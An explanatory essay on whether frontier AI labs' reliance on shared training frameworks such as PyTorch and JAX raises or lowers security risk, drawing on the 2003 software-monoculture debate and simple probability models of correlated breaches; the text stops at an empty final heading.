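# Monoculture risk and many-eyes security in shared machine-learning training frameworks

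## Training frameworks and what frontier labs share

A training framework is a software library that engineers use to define and train machine-learning models. The two most important for large models are PyTorch, which engineers at Facebook (now Meta) created, and JAX, which Google develops. Both are open source, so anyone may read the code, copy it and propose changes. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, mostly train on these libraries or on private software built on top of them. Their reliance on a few common codebases raises an old question in computer security about whether running the same code makes organizations safer or more exposed.

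### What a framework does

A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion. The framework stores these numbers in tensors, which are grids with any number of dimensions. A list is a one-dimensional tensor, and a table is a two-dimensional one.

Training repeats one step many times. The model makes predictions on a batch of data, a formula turns the errors into a single number (the loss), and the framework works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little. For example, a model with one parameter, w = 3, that multiplies its input by w predicts 6 for an input of 2. If the right answer is 5, the squared error is 1, and its slope with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 5) × 2 = 4. Subtracting a tenth of the slope from w gives w = 2.6, a prediction of 5.2 and an error of 0.04.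 Real models need this slope for every parameter, through hundreds of chained operations. The engineer writes only the forward calculation, and the framework tracks the operations and applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through them. This is called automatic differentiation, and it is the main reason people use a framework.

The arithmetic runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of multiplications at once, or on Google's equivalent, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on the chip and does one job, such as multiplying two matrices. It is unrelated to an operating system kernel. PyTorch includes ATen, a large library of basic operators that call such kernels.

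No single chip can hold a trillion parameters, so the framework and its companion libraries also have to move data between chips. DeepSeek trained its previous large model on 2,048 NVIDIA GPUs, eight to a machine. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it put successive groups of layers on different GPUs, spread the model's specialized sub-networks ("experts") over 64 GPUs in eight machines, and ran copies of the model on different data, combining the results. Google used 4,096 TPUs to train the 7-billion-parameter version of *Gemma* (2024), its family of open models. *Gemini* (2023) explains that one Python process directs the entire training run for Google's flagship models.

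### The layers of a training stack

Several layers of software lie between the engineer's model definition and the chip. The lowest layer consists of the driver, which the operating system uses to control the chip, and a runtime that launches kernels and manages the chip's memory. The next layer contains libraries of ready-made kernels, a compiler that turns a general description of a calculation into code for a particular chip, and software that passes data among chips. The framework sits above these. On top of the framework, a lab runs distributed-training libraries, tools that save checkpoints (snapshots of the parameters from which a run can resume), and its own code for the model, the data and job scheduling. Together, these layers make up the training stack.

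The names differ by hardware. The table's JAX column draws on Google Cloud's *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX* and on Gemma, and its Huawei column draws on *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Huawei's Ascend chips.

| Layer | PyTorch on NVIDIA GPUs | JAX on Google TPUs | PyTorch on Huawei Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime | CUDA | Pathways (across many chips) | CANN runtime |
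| Kernels | cuBLAS, Triton kernels | Pallas, Tokamax | CANN operator library |
| Compiler | NVCC, Triton | XLA | CANN graph compiler |
| Communication | NCCL | GSPMD partitioner, Pathways | HCCL |
| Framework | PyTorch | JAX | PyTorch with the torch_npu backend |

Two labs can therefore have only one row in common. A mistake in PyTorch's own code could affect labs on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips, while a mistake in NCCL would affect only the lab on NVIDIA chips. Mark Collier, executive director of the PyTorch Foundation, claims in TFiR's *AI Infrastructure Lock-In* that nobody would consider shipping a new chip without testing it fully on PyTorch. He has an interest in promoting PyTorch, but the Huawei column is consistent with his claim.

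Google Cloud describes JAX as a narrow core surrounded by loosely coupled components, including Orbax for checkpoints, MaxText for training large models, and Tunix for the later stages of training. An outsider who knows that a lab uses JAX therefore knows little about which of these components it has installed.

Reinforcement learning has also expanded the training stack. In this phase, which follows the initial training on text, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Producing attempts is inference, the same process that generates a chatbot's replies, so inference servers have to run inside the training loop. DeepSeek's engineers connected their training stack to a generation service that logs each token (a word or piece of a word) as the model produces it, so that an interrupted attempt can resume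 where it stopped. For tasks in which the model runs code, they built a sandbox platform, and one of its clusters manages hundreds of thousands of isolated environments at once.

Other developers can use existing software for the inference part. When the PyTorch Foundation adopted vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, it advertised built-in support for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developers of a rival server, SGLang, put reinforcement-learning integration on their 2025 roadmap, according to a PyTorch announcement that lists xAI among SGLang's supporters. This changes the security of training, because a training run now includes software designed to answer requests over a network.

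### Which lab uses which framework

The public record does not support the common claim that all frontier labs train on PyTorch. That record is patchy, though, and for several labs it consists of old announcements and remarks by suppliers.

The evidence is firmest for Google DeepMind, whose technical reports on Gemini and Gemma both name JAX, Pathways and the XLA compiler. Those reports are two to three years old, but Google sells much the same stack to its cloud customers, and nothing suggests that the company has moved away from it.

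In January 2020, OpenAI announced that it was standardizing on PyTorch (OpenAI, 2020), though VentureBeat quoted the company as planning to use other frameworks "when there's a specific technical reason to do so". The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that OpenAI released openly, cites the papers on PyTorch and on Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. The PyTorch Foundation also lists OpenAI as a user, along with Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, though it has an incentive to make that list long. PyTorch is very probably still OpenAI's main framework, but none of this evidence describes how the company trains its closed flagship models.

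Meta most likely trains on PyTorch, but this is an inference from its role in creating and extending the framework, which is weaker evidence than a training report. Meta has published its own history of how its engineers built PyTorch and merged it with Caffe2, an earlier production framework. Collier credits the company with contributing Helion, a newer layer for writing kernels.

Public evidence suggests that Anthropic trains its models with JAX, but it isn't conclusive. Google wrote in November 2025 that Anthropic, xAI and Apple use JAX as one of their tools for building foundation models. Lockwood (2025), in *JAX*, a page of public research notes, cites Anthropic's postmortem of three service faults as evidence that the company uses JAX for inference, which doesn't show that it also trains with JAX. Anthropic says it uses a mix of Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and NVIDIA's GPUs.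 XLA compiles for both GPUs and TPUs, so a lab can use different kinds of chip with the same framework.

xAI trained its first model, Grok-1, with JAX, as Lockwood also records. Its owner, Elon Musk, has since announced a break. International Business Times Australia's *SpaceX Develops Custom AI Training Stack in C for Massive Compute Cluster* covers his statement of May 2026 that SpaceX had nearly finished an in-house training system in the C language, for 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs, with a speed more than ten times that of JAX. Later in the year he wrote that the company had "dumped JAX/SGLang" and rewritten its reinforcement-learning and inference software in C and C++, a post that The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite* reproduces. Both statements rest on Musk's word. The second does not say which software handled Grok 4.8's initial training.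 And since the cluster consists of NVIDIA chips, NVIDIA's driver presumably remains at the bottom of whatever xAI has written.

The phrase "in-house framework" can be ambiguous, as DeepSeek's case shows. Its V3 report says that its engineers wrote their framework, HAI-LLM, "from the ground up". Digital Watch's *AI firm DeepSeek opens up on model deployment tech*, which covers the lab's 2025 software announcement, describes the training framework as a layer on PyTorch and the inference engine as a modified vLLM. Both descriptions can be true if DeepSeek wrote the distributed-training layer itself and kept PyTorch underneath, and the V4 report supports that reading. For V4, the engineers traced the model's calculations with TorchFX, a PyTorch tool, so they were still using PyTorch in 2026. But they replaced the vast majority of the ATen operators the model would have needed with their own kernels,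 and used their own library, DeepGEMM, instead of NVIDIA's cuBLAS for matrix multiplication.

OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek appear to belong to the PyTorch family of frameworks, and Google and, at least partly, Anthropic to the JAX family. xAI started in the JAX family and may have left it. The six labs therefore do not all share one framework, and a flaw in PyTorch alone would not reach all of them through their training frameworks. The two families still have some software in common. JAX on an NVIDIA GPU depends on the same driver as PyTorch, and Google Cloud offers vLLM, a PyTorch Foundation project, for serving models on TPUs. The most widely shared software may be outside the training frameworks.

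### What labs change for themselves

Two labs that use the same framework rarely run identical code. A lab may fork the framework, which means copying it and developing the copy separately, as DeepSeek did with vLLM. It may also pin versions, fixing the exact release of each library a program installs so that an update cannot change a job halfway through. Even a small experiment may need more than one release. *LCT* (2026), a paper on compressing tensors during training, used PyTorch 2.14 for its main tests and kept a setup with 2.11 for older GPUs. Frontier labs seldom disclose which releases they have pinned.

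Such changes can be extensive. vLLM-Ascend, the version of vLLM for Huawei's chips, is a separate codebase that rewrites or overrides large parts of the original, and its features only partly match the original's and vary by release. A mistake in the rewritten code would affect only Ascend users, but they would share any mistake in the remaining code with other vLLM users, and a fix to the original would not automatically reach them. DeepSeek avoids cuBLAS's mistakes where it uses its own kernels instead, but its engineers wrote many of those kernels in TileLang, an open-source kernel language, so the lab is exposed to any mistakes in TileLang. Separately owned projects can also share flaws through copied code, as ShadowMQ showed when developers of several inference servers were found to have copied the same unsafe pattern.

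### Security terms

A flaw is a mistake in code, and a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use. Most public discussion refers to a vulnerability by its CVE number, its identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know about before the software's developers have a fix for it. A patch is a code change that removes a flaw, and it protects only those who install it.

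Some harmful code is added deliberately. Developers usually install libraries from a package registry, a public server such as the Python Package Index that hosts released versions for download. If an attacker compromises a release by inserting malicious code, everyone who installs that release receives that code.

Deserialization turns stored or transmitted bytes back into live objects, for example when a program loads a checkpoint. It is a security risk in machine learning because pickle, Python's traditional serialization format, allows a file to contain instructions that run as the program loads it. Collier calls this behavior about the worst thing one could describe to a security researcher. His foundation now hosts SafeTensors, a replacement format that came from Hugging Face.

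### The two claims

In 2003, Dan Geer and colleagues argued that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk because computers running the same software fail together. By the same argument, one flaw or malicious release in a shared training framework could expose several labs at once. The opposing argument, known as Linus's law ("given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow"), is that people find and fix flaws in shared open code sooner than any lab could alone. On this view, a lab that left the common framework would take on undiscovered risks in place of known ones.

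## The monoculture argument and its critics

The monoculture argument comes from a dispute over Microsoft Windows. In August 2003 the Blaster worm, a program that copies itself across networks, infected more than 1.4 million machines in less than a month through one flaw in Windows, according to *Risks of Monoculture* in Communications of the ACM. The following month, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that the near-universal use of Windows was itself a danger. The trade association that published their paper had been warning about Microsoft's dominance since the antitrust case of the 1990s, but said the seven authors had reached their conclusions independently.

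### The argument of 2003

Geer and his co-authors began by observing that computers running the same software have the same flaws. They cited a market estimate that Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. An attacker who found a flaw in one home computer had therefore found it in nearly all of them.

They also argued that attacks on such a population cascade. Each infected computer attacks others, usually successfully because they have the same flaw. The share of identical machines affects whether the outbreak grows. If an infected computer reaches two others before someone cleans it, and 90 percent of computers have the flaw, it infects 1.8 others on average and the outbreak grows. If only 40 percent have the flaw, it infects 0.8 others on average and the outbreak dies out.

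The authors argued that patches did not solve this problem because too many people failed to install them. Microsoft had released the relevant patch six months before the Slammer worm struck in 2003. Some users lacked the skill or interest to keep up. Operators of critical infrastructure had the skill, but they depended too heavily on stable systems to risk a hasty change.

The last step in the argument is that redundancy, or keeping spare copies of a system, works well against random faults but not against an attack that can reach every copy. If each of two servers fails on one day in a hundred, independently of the other, both fail on the same day only once in ten thousand days. But a worm that gets into the first server will get into an identical spare by the same route. The authors concluded that only diversification, the use of more than one kind of system, protects against such an attack.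 They proposed that no operating system should make up more than half of the installed base in a critical industry or a government, and that vendors should support common standards so that different systems could work together.

None of these steps depends on Microsoft being the supplier. The authors wrote that their case would apply to any entity with similar dominance, and Geer said in an interview, quoted in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, that an all-Linux monoculture would be "just as bad". The argument therefore also covers an open-source framework such as PyTorch.

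Much of the paper is about Microsoft, though, and that part applies poorly to training frameworks. The paper blames the company for tying its products together through undocumented interfaces, which made them hard to replace, but anyone can read PyTorch's interfaces. It also estimates that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors. That estimate comes from code size rather than a count of flaws. It takes Windows to have four to six times as much code and assumes that complexity, and flaws with it, grows with the square of code size. PyTorch's flaw rate would have to be tested.

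### Is a frontier lab a unique target or part of a cascade?

Geer and colleagues counted an attack as a threat to society only if it hit a unique and indispensable target, such as an airport's flight control, or cascaded uncontrollably from one machine to the next. The two kinds of attack call for different defenses. Society can identify its unique targets and concentrate money and skilled people around them, but it cannot do that for millions of home computers, so Geer and colleagues wanted diversity there. In *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Geer called every computer security event outside these two categories "a private tragedy".

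A frontier lab looks more like the unique target. Only a few exist, attackers know their names, and each holds model parameters worth stealing. A worm could not easily travel from OpenAI's training machines to Google's, since competitors have little reason to connect them. The fit is imperfect, because an airport cannot go an hour without flight control, whereas a lab can survive losing a training run. Still, by the paper's reasoning, a lab should mainly spend heavily on its defenses, and its choice of framework would matter much less.

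The cascade argument applies almost unchanged within a single lab. The 256 machines on which DeepSeek trained V3 presumably ran nearly identical software and exchanged data constantly, so an attacker who could break into one could probably break into the rest.

The other complication is that several labs can suffer the same attack without infecting one another, as when each installs the same malicious release. This is correlated exposure without a cascade, which the two categories of 2003 do not cover well.

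### Who pays for a monoculture?

In *Monoculture* (2004), a post on his blog Freedom to Tinker, Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten explained why users may not avoid common software even if it is more dangerous. He called the extra security risk of a popular product the "monoculture penalty". It arises because attackers prefer products with many users and because malicious software spreads faster when most of the machines it reaches are vulnerable.

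Users weigh the penalty against the benefits of compatibility, and Felten accepted that the benefits of a monoculture might outweigh it. But each new user also raises the penalty for everyone else, and has no reason to take that into account. Suppose that the penalty per user, in arbitrary units, equals the number of users. Four labs on one framework each bear a penalty of 4, for a total of 16. When a fifth joins, each lab's penalty rises to 5 and the total to 25. The newcomer weighed the benefits of joining against a penalty of 5, but the total rose by 9. Economists call the difference of 4, which falls on the other labs, an externality. Felten saw no practical way for the other users to pay the newcomer to stay away.

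For AI labs the externality is probably smaller than in this example. Worms do not spread between labs, which removes one source of the penalty. PyTorch also has so many users outside the frontier labs that adding a lab barely changes its appeal to ordinary criminals. One more lab could matter to an attacker interested only in frontier labs, since a single exploit would then work against one more of them. A lab that joins may also bring engineers who find and fix flaws for everybody. Felten's post omits this benefit, which the many-eyes argument depends on.

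### The case against diversity

In CITP's *Monoculture Debate*, Felten also described a public debate between Geer and Scott Charney, then Microsoft's chief security strategist. Charney disputed the remedy more than the danger. He said that an even split between two operating systems would be very expensive and that attackers would learn to write attacks that worked on both. They might not need to, because Slammer had caused great disruption while affecting fewer than 0.2 percent of the machines on the internet.

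The arithmetic supports him on this point. Each machine infected by a fast worm may contact thousands of others. At a thousand contacts each, a flaw present in 0.2 percent of machines still yields two new infections per infected machine, so the outbreak grows, and a cap of 50 percent would not have stopped it. When the moderator polled the audience, Felten raised his hand for both men. He thought Geer was right about the danger and Charney was right that the critics of monoculture had no compelling remedy.

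One exchange in the comments under Felten's post is especially relevant to AI labs. A reader imagined a market split equally among three operating systems, where taking over any one third of the computers would be enough to flood the internet with traffic. Diversity would then make matters worse, because attackers would have three chances to find a suitable flaw. The reply conceded this for traffic floods but noted that diversity would still help a little against attacks that erase hard disks, because the damage there depends on how many machines the attacker reaches. Whether diversity helps therefore depends on whether the harm comes from losing any part of the machines or all of them.

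Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 paper with six others, later changed his emphasis. In *Software Monoculture* (2010), he still held that monocultures are dangerous but found three flaws in the analysis.

He first objected that computers are not as alike as potatoes. The Storm worm infected between 1 million and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most 1 percent. Machines with the same operating system had different firewalls, antivirus software and patches. Labs also modify their frameworks and pin different releases, so an attack that relies on one version's exact behavior may fail at another lab. These differences offer less protection against an attacker who has chosen a particular lab and can study its setup and adapt.

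Schneier's next objection was cost. A company that runs two systems needs expertise in both, and he thought that one system locked down by experts was far safer than two run by people who knew each less well. Aucsmith had made a similar point in his 2003 reply to Geer. He wrote that an airline standardizes its aircraft to save on purchasing, operation and maintenance, rather than buying as many types as possible so that a design defect cannot ground its whole fleet.

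Schneier's remaining objection was that two varieties are hardly better than one, since the potatoes of South America owe their resilience to hundreds. Worse, a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component, so a network with two systems is open to attacks on either. This objection is serious for a lab that runs PyTorch and JAX side by side on machines that trust each other, because a flaw in either framework could let an attacker in.

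Schneier's arguments about cost and weakest components are weaker as objections to different labs making different choices, because they concern diversity within an organization, while the danger of all labs failing together depends on diversity between organizations. Several readers of his essay noticed this, and one pointed out that a single farmer may grow only one or two varieties of potato, but what matters is whether the whole countryside grows the same one. If OpenAI uses PyTorch and Google uses JAX, neither has to master two frameworks or take on the other's flaws.

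Marcus Ranum, a security engineer who had written a rebuttal to the 2003 paper, called the whole concept of software monoculture "ridiculous" in a post to a mailing list for firewall specialists (Ranum, 2005). He argued that the cost of administering systems rises sharply as they become more varied. He and Schneier debated the subject again in 2010. According to analysts at Securosis, Ranum argued that organizations patch at different rates, that many systems are only loosely connected, and that the internet had kept running through fifteen years of weekly break-ins.

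Securosis agreed with his conclusion but gave different reasons. It argued that companies are better at recovering from disasters than at preventing them, so they restore their data, patch and carry on. Smaller vendors' software also has flaws, so a diverse population would still suffer break-ins, although attackers would have to work harder for each one. Recovery works well against a worm that crashes machines, but it doesn't help a lab whose parameters an attacker has copied, because the lab cannot take them back.

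### Geer's restatement

Four years after the original paper, Geer (2007) returned to the subject in *The Evolution of Security*, where he treated the choice between monoculture and diversity as a trade-off and conceded more to the other side. An organization may be able to manage all its computers by automation if they are alike, but no single attack can compromise them all if they differ. He set out the four outcomes in a table. Without an attack, the organization with a monoculture does better and the diverse one has wasted its money, but only the diverse organization survives an attack.

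The first of his two pieces of evidence for diversity was a set of simulations at George Mason University, in which the risk of general collapse jumped once about 40 percent of computers were alike. The 40 percent figure is specific to the simulated network, because the threshold depends on how many machines each infected one can reach. Six labs that do not infect each other have no such threshold.

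The second came from honeybees. A honeybee queen mates with about twelve males, at considerable risk to herself and the hive, so her workers are genetically varied. Researchers compared these colonies with ones whose queens had mated once. Both kinds were equally likely to catch an infection, but the varied colonies resisted its effects much better. A larger proportion of their workers survived, and survival varied less between colonies. Geer admitted that the step from bees to computers was speculative, but the result is still a useful illustration of how diversity may make a total loss less likely without changing the chance of some infection.

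### Randomized copies of the same program

Diversity can also come from varying copies of a single product. Microsoft announced in 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its memory layout to resist worms, and Geer felt "total vindication" (eWeek, *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006). Cornell computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider concluded in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that a monoculture combined with this kind of automated diversity is a very sensible defense.

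Their reasoning came out of a workshop on the US Air Force's plan to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Schneider (2008) presents the results in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, which classifies attacks by the kind of mistake they exploit. The table's examples from machine-learning training are illustrations that the workshop did not discuss.

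| Attack | Whose mistake it exploits | Effect of running identical systems | Example in a training cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | An administrator's or user's | Helps, because experts can secure one setup with care | Someone leaves an inference server open to the internet |
| Technology | The software builder's | Hurts, because one exploit works everywhere | A memory error in the framework's compiled code |
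| Trust | The system or network designer's | Helps somewhat, because the attacker has no weaker variety to choose | Every machine accepts whatever its neighbors send |

Birman and Schneider believed that configuration mistakes were the most common source of vulnerabilities, though the workshop had no data to confirm it. They therefore advised the Air Force to go ahead with the monoculture. They expected attackers to then turn to technology attacks, which randomization is meant to counter.

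A buffer overflow, the kind of flaw that Blaster used, lets an attacker overwrite adjacent memory by sending more data than the program has reserved space for. If that memory holds the address of the instruction that the program will run next, the attacker can redirect the program to other code. But the attacker has to know where that code is. On identical computers it is in the same place, so an exploit that works on the attacker's own machine works on all of them. Address space layout randomization puts the program's parts at random locations on each machine. The program works as before, but the attacker's address points to the wrong place, so the attack usually crashes the program.

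If there are 65,536 equally likely layouts, a blind guess has a one in 65,536 chance of succeeding at one lab and about a one in 4.3 billion chance of succeeding at two. Randomization gives labs the benefit that the monoculture's critics wanted from diversity, without the work of maintaining two frameworks. However, the protection is only probabilistic. A researcher who spoke at the workshop had defeated some randomization schemes, and a crash record can reveal the secret layout to an attacker.

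The method's drawback is that it turns some break-ins into crashes. This worried Birman and Schneider, because an air force needs its computers to keep running in combat. The tradeoff should suit a lab better, because a lab can restart a crashed training run from the last checkpoint but cannot undo the theft of a model.

The important limits for training frameworks are that the workshop's findings exclude interpreted languages and attacks that use an interface exactly as its designers defined it. Engineers write most of their model code in Python, an interpreted language, which means another program reads and carries out the code as it runs. Unsafe deserialization is an attack of the second kind, since pickle files may contain instructions by design. Randomization changes a program's layout but not its behavior, so every randomized copy of Python will carry out those instructions. A malicious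 release would also get through, because its code is part of the program being randomized.

Randomization can still help when a loader's flaw is a memory error, as with CVE-2026-24747 in PyTorch's checkpoint loading. Whether it helps depends more on the kind of flaw than on which part of the framework contains it. Automated diversity therefore protects training stacks only partially, helping most in the compiled layers and doing almost nothing against malicious files and releases.

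### The argument applied to AI labs

The modern version of the argument is that one flaw or malicious release in shared software can lead to breaches at several labs. It holds only if the labs' other defenses do not stop the attacker and the labs do not install a fix in time. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published notes in 2026 making this kind of claim about AI software. The notes are AI-assisted and unreviewed, so they are evidence only that the claim is in circulation.

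The premise that shared software means shared flaws applies only partly to training frameworks, because the labs are split between PyTorch and JAX. It applies most strongly to software that both groups may use, such as NVIDIA's driver and the inference servers.

The premise about slow patching also applies to training frameworks, for a reason Geer and colleagues gave in 2003. Like the operators of critical infrastructure they described, a lab that has pinned its versions for a long training run may know about a fix for some time before it can install it.

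Their premise about users does not apply to frontier labs. They thought the risk was growing fastest among ordinary people who could not be expected to understand security. Frontier labs employ specialists, can monitor their networks and can follow Schneier's recommendation to put all the eggs in one basket and guard it. But the labs' likely opponents are also more capable than most worm writers. Birman and Schneider noted that a state is unlikely to use a subtle attack while an obvious one still works. The scarcity of recorded attacks on frameworks may therefore mean only that attackers have had easier ways in.

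Much of the original case for diversity depended on the cascade, which does not carry over between labs. Geer's closing argument in 2007 was that a varied population need not be perfect because, by the law of large numbers, some members will fail but most will not. That is reassuring for millions of desktops, but half a dozen labs are too few for the law to apply. If one stolen model is enough to do the harm, it helps little that the other five labs were not breached.

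## One lab or all of them: how shared flaws change the odds

If private frameworks are no safer than a shared one, sharing makes it less likely that attackers get into at least one lab and more likely that they get into all of them. The following example shows the size of both effects, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates of the real risk.

### Five labs, one framework or five

Suppose five labs each face a 5 percent chance, called the hazard, of a breach through their training framework in a given period, such as a year. If all five use the same framework, then in the extreme case any usable flaw breaches all of them. There is a 95 percent chance that no such flaw turns up and a 5 percent chance that all five labs are breached. The chance of at least one breach is therefore also 5 percent.

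If each lab instead has its own equally secure stack, and the stacks fail independently, each lab has a 0.95 probability of escaping a breach. The probability that all five escape is 0.95⁵, or 0.774, so the chance of at least one breach is 22.6 percent. The chance that all five are breached is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million.

The expected number of breached labs per period is 0.25 in both cases, so 400 periods would bring 100 breaches on average. On the shared framework, they would come in 20 periods, with five breaches in each. With separate stacks, they would be spread over about 90 periods, mostly one at a time.

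| Arrangement | At least one lab | Four or more labs | All five labs | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared framework | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.25 |
| Two frameworks (three labs on one, two on the other) | 9.75% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25 |
| Five independent stacks | 22.6% | 0.003% | 0.00003% | 0.25 |

The middle row is closest to the real split between PyTorch and JAX, although it leaves out the software both families share.

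*Should Cyber-Insurance Providers Invest in Software Security?* (Laszka and Grossklags, 2015) presents a model with the same structure. A company in the model suffers an incident if any of its software has a vulnerability or if it makes a mistake of its own, such as a configuration error. In one example, two companies each face a 50 percent risk of an incident. The probability that both suffer one is 25 percent if they use entirely different software, and 50 percent if they use exactly the same software and make no mistakes of their own. A lab that knows its own risk exactly may therefore not know how likely it is to fail along with the others.

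Real cases should lie between the limits, because labs have other defenses. For example, there might be a 10 percent chance that a usable flaw turns up in the shared framework, and each lab might independently stop half of the attacks that use it. Each lab's chance of a breach is still 5 percent, but the chance that at least one of the five labs is breached is now 9.7 percent, and the chance that all five are is 0.3 percent.

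### Which harm needs how many breaches?

An attacker needs only one breach to steal a dangerous model. If the model could help its holder attack power grids or make biological weapons, the first theft from any lab does much more damage than a second. For this kind of harm, five separate stacks of equal quality are more than four times as risky as one shared framework.

An attacker who wanted to halt all frontier training, or to corrupt every lab's models so that nobody had a clean one to compare with, would have to get into every lab or nearly every one. The shared framework is far worse against these harms, with a 5 percent chance of four or more breaches, compared with 0.003 percent without it.

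Other losses, such as the time engineers spend cleaning up, add up across labs. If every breach causes the same loss, the average loss is the same whether labs share a framework or use separate ones.

Whether a shared framework or separate stacks lead to less harm on average depends on how harm grows with the number of breached labs. If the first theft does 100 units of harm and each further theft does 10, the average harm is 7 units with the shared framework and about 23 with separate stacks. If harm instead grows with the square of the number of breached labs, so that one breach does 1 unit of harm and five do 25, the average is 1.25 units with the shared framework and 0.30 with separate stacks.

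*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, sorts such problems by how reliability depends on people's efforts. It depends on the smallest effort in a weakest-link case, the sum of all efforts in a total-effort case, and the largest effort in a best-shot case. Model theft is a weakest-link problem, since careful labs cannot make up for a careless one. Stopping the whole field is closer to a best-shot problem, since one well-defended lab can keep training. Schneier's weakest-component objection is the weakest-link case inside one organization.

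The labs are not equally valuable targets, which slightly weakens the case against separate stacks. If only two of the five hold a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, the chance that at least one of those two is breached is 9.75 percent with separate stacks, compared with 5 percent on a shared framework.

### Worse private stacks

The example has so far assumed that each lab's private stack is as safe as the shared framework it replaces. If each private stack instead has a hazard of 10 percent, the chance of at least one breach rises to 41 percent and the expected number of breached labs doubles to 0.5. The chance of five breaches is still only 0.001 percent. Even poor private stacks would therefore protect against a harm that requires breaching every lab, provided that their flaws were independent.

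If five labs each run a private stack with hazard p, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. This is below the shared framework's 5 percent only if p is below about 1.02 percent, so each private stack would have to be roughly five times as safe as the shared framework. If only two labs hold something worth stealing, each needs a hazard below about 2.5 percent, half that of the shared framework. In general, each private stack must be safer than the shared framework by a factor roughly equal to the number of labs with something worth stealing.

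Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, simulated attacks on a computer network, modeling them down to individual applications, library functions and operating-system functions. Diversity did not always make the network safer, because the result depended largely on how vulnerable the alternative versions were. When diversity did help, it helped more at several layers of software than at one. A lab that replaced its framework but kept the same driver and inference server would miss that extra benefit.

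Whether labs share a framework may also affect how much they spend on security. Brolley, Cimon and Riordan (2020) modeled companies that hold financial clients' money and data while an attacker tries to break in. In the model, competition lowered fees and security spending, and potentially left the companies more vulnerable than a single platform would be. AI labs also compete, and a lab in a hurry may neglect its private stack. But the comparison is loose, because a lab that writes its own framework bears much of the loss from a breach, while the companies in the model hold other people's assets.

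### Common causes

Separate stacks can fail together from a common cause, such as a flaw in a driver they all use. Suppose that 1.5 percentage points of each lab's 5 percent hazard come from causes that hit every lab at once. The rest, about 3.55 percent per lab, is independent. The probability that no lab is breached is 0.985 × 0.9645⁵, or 0.822, so the chance of at least one breach is 17.8 percent. The chance that all five labs are breached is 1.5 percent.

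Common causes slightly reduce the risk of at least one breach, because some breaches now coincide, but they raise the chance of losing all five labs from one in 3.2 million to one in 67. The lower figure holds only if the labs' breaches are almost entirely independent. If even a modest part of the hazard is shared, that part accounts for nearly all of the risk of losing every lab, and the quality of each lab's private code hardly affects it.

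Labs' failures can coincide even if the labs share no code. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* considers backup systems whose chance of failing varies with the conditions in which they operate. Such systems are less reliable together than they would be if they failed independently. For AI labs, the conditions could include how many skilled attackers are interested in them. Suppose each lab's chance of a breach is 1 percent in a quiet year and 9 percent in a hostile one, and both kinds of year are equally common. The average is 5 percent, but the chance that five labs are all breached in the same year is about nine times what it would be if breaches were independent, because a hostile year raises the risk for every lab.

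Different products can also contain the same vulnerabilities. *Software diversity for improved network security*, by Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues, adds this problem to the usual analysis. In its simulations, assuming that vulnerabilities were independent led to an overestimate of the effort an attacker would need.

### Attackers choose where to spend their effort

The hazard depends on how hard people attack the software as well as on its quality. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) adds to Felten's point about popular products that a common code base makes an attack cheaper to develop for the same or a greater reward. It cites a formal model by O'Donnell in which criminals would not profit from writing malware for Apple's Mac OS until the system had at least one-sixth of the market.

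A shared framework can lose its safety advantage if it attracts more attacks. If each attempt on a private stack succeeds 1 percent of the time and attackers make five attempts, the hazard is 4.9 percent. A shared framework that is four times as safe per attempt but attracts four times as many attempts also has a hazard of 4.9 percent. The hazard of the shared framework in the main example could therefore be above 5 percent, but it would have to reach 22.6 percent to match the theft risk of five independent stacks.

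The comparison also assumes that attackers try as hard to breach each of the five private stacks as they would the single shared one. Suppose instead that an attacker has a fixed budget, enough for a 5 percent chance of finding a usable flaw in one framework, and that each hour of searching is equally likely to succeed. If the attacker splits that budget evenly over five equally difficult stacks, the chance of breaching each one is about 1.02 percent. The chance of at least one breach is still 5 percent, but the expected number of breached labs falls from 0.25 to 0.05. With a fixed budget, separate stacks therefore don't increase the risk of theft, and they reduce the other risks.

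This is probably the most important objection to the claim that monoculture protects against theft. How much it matters depends on who the attackers are. A criminal group may well have a fixed budget, and the logic of O'Donnell's model suggests that it would ignore a framework with one user. A government that badly wants to steal an AI model has the resources to search several stacks, and several governments may be searching at once. *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience* (2019), an overview from Johns Hopkins, also predicts that an attacker's effort will rise with the number of software packages attacked, but not at a constant rate. Techniques learned on one framework may make the next one easier to attack.

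An attacker who needs only one model can also pick the easiest lab. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* adds a "weakest target" game to Varian's three cases to cover such attacks. If labs used separate frameworks of unequal quality, the attacker would look for the worst one. If they shared a framework, they would still differ in their other defenses, but not in the quality of the framework.

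### The warning from the first breach

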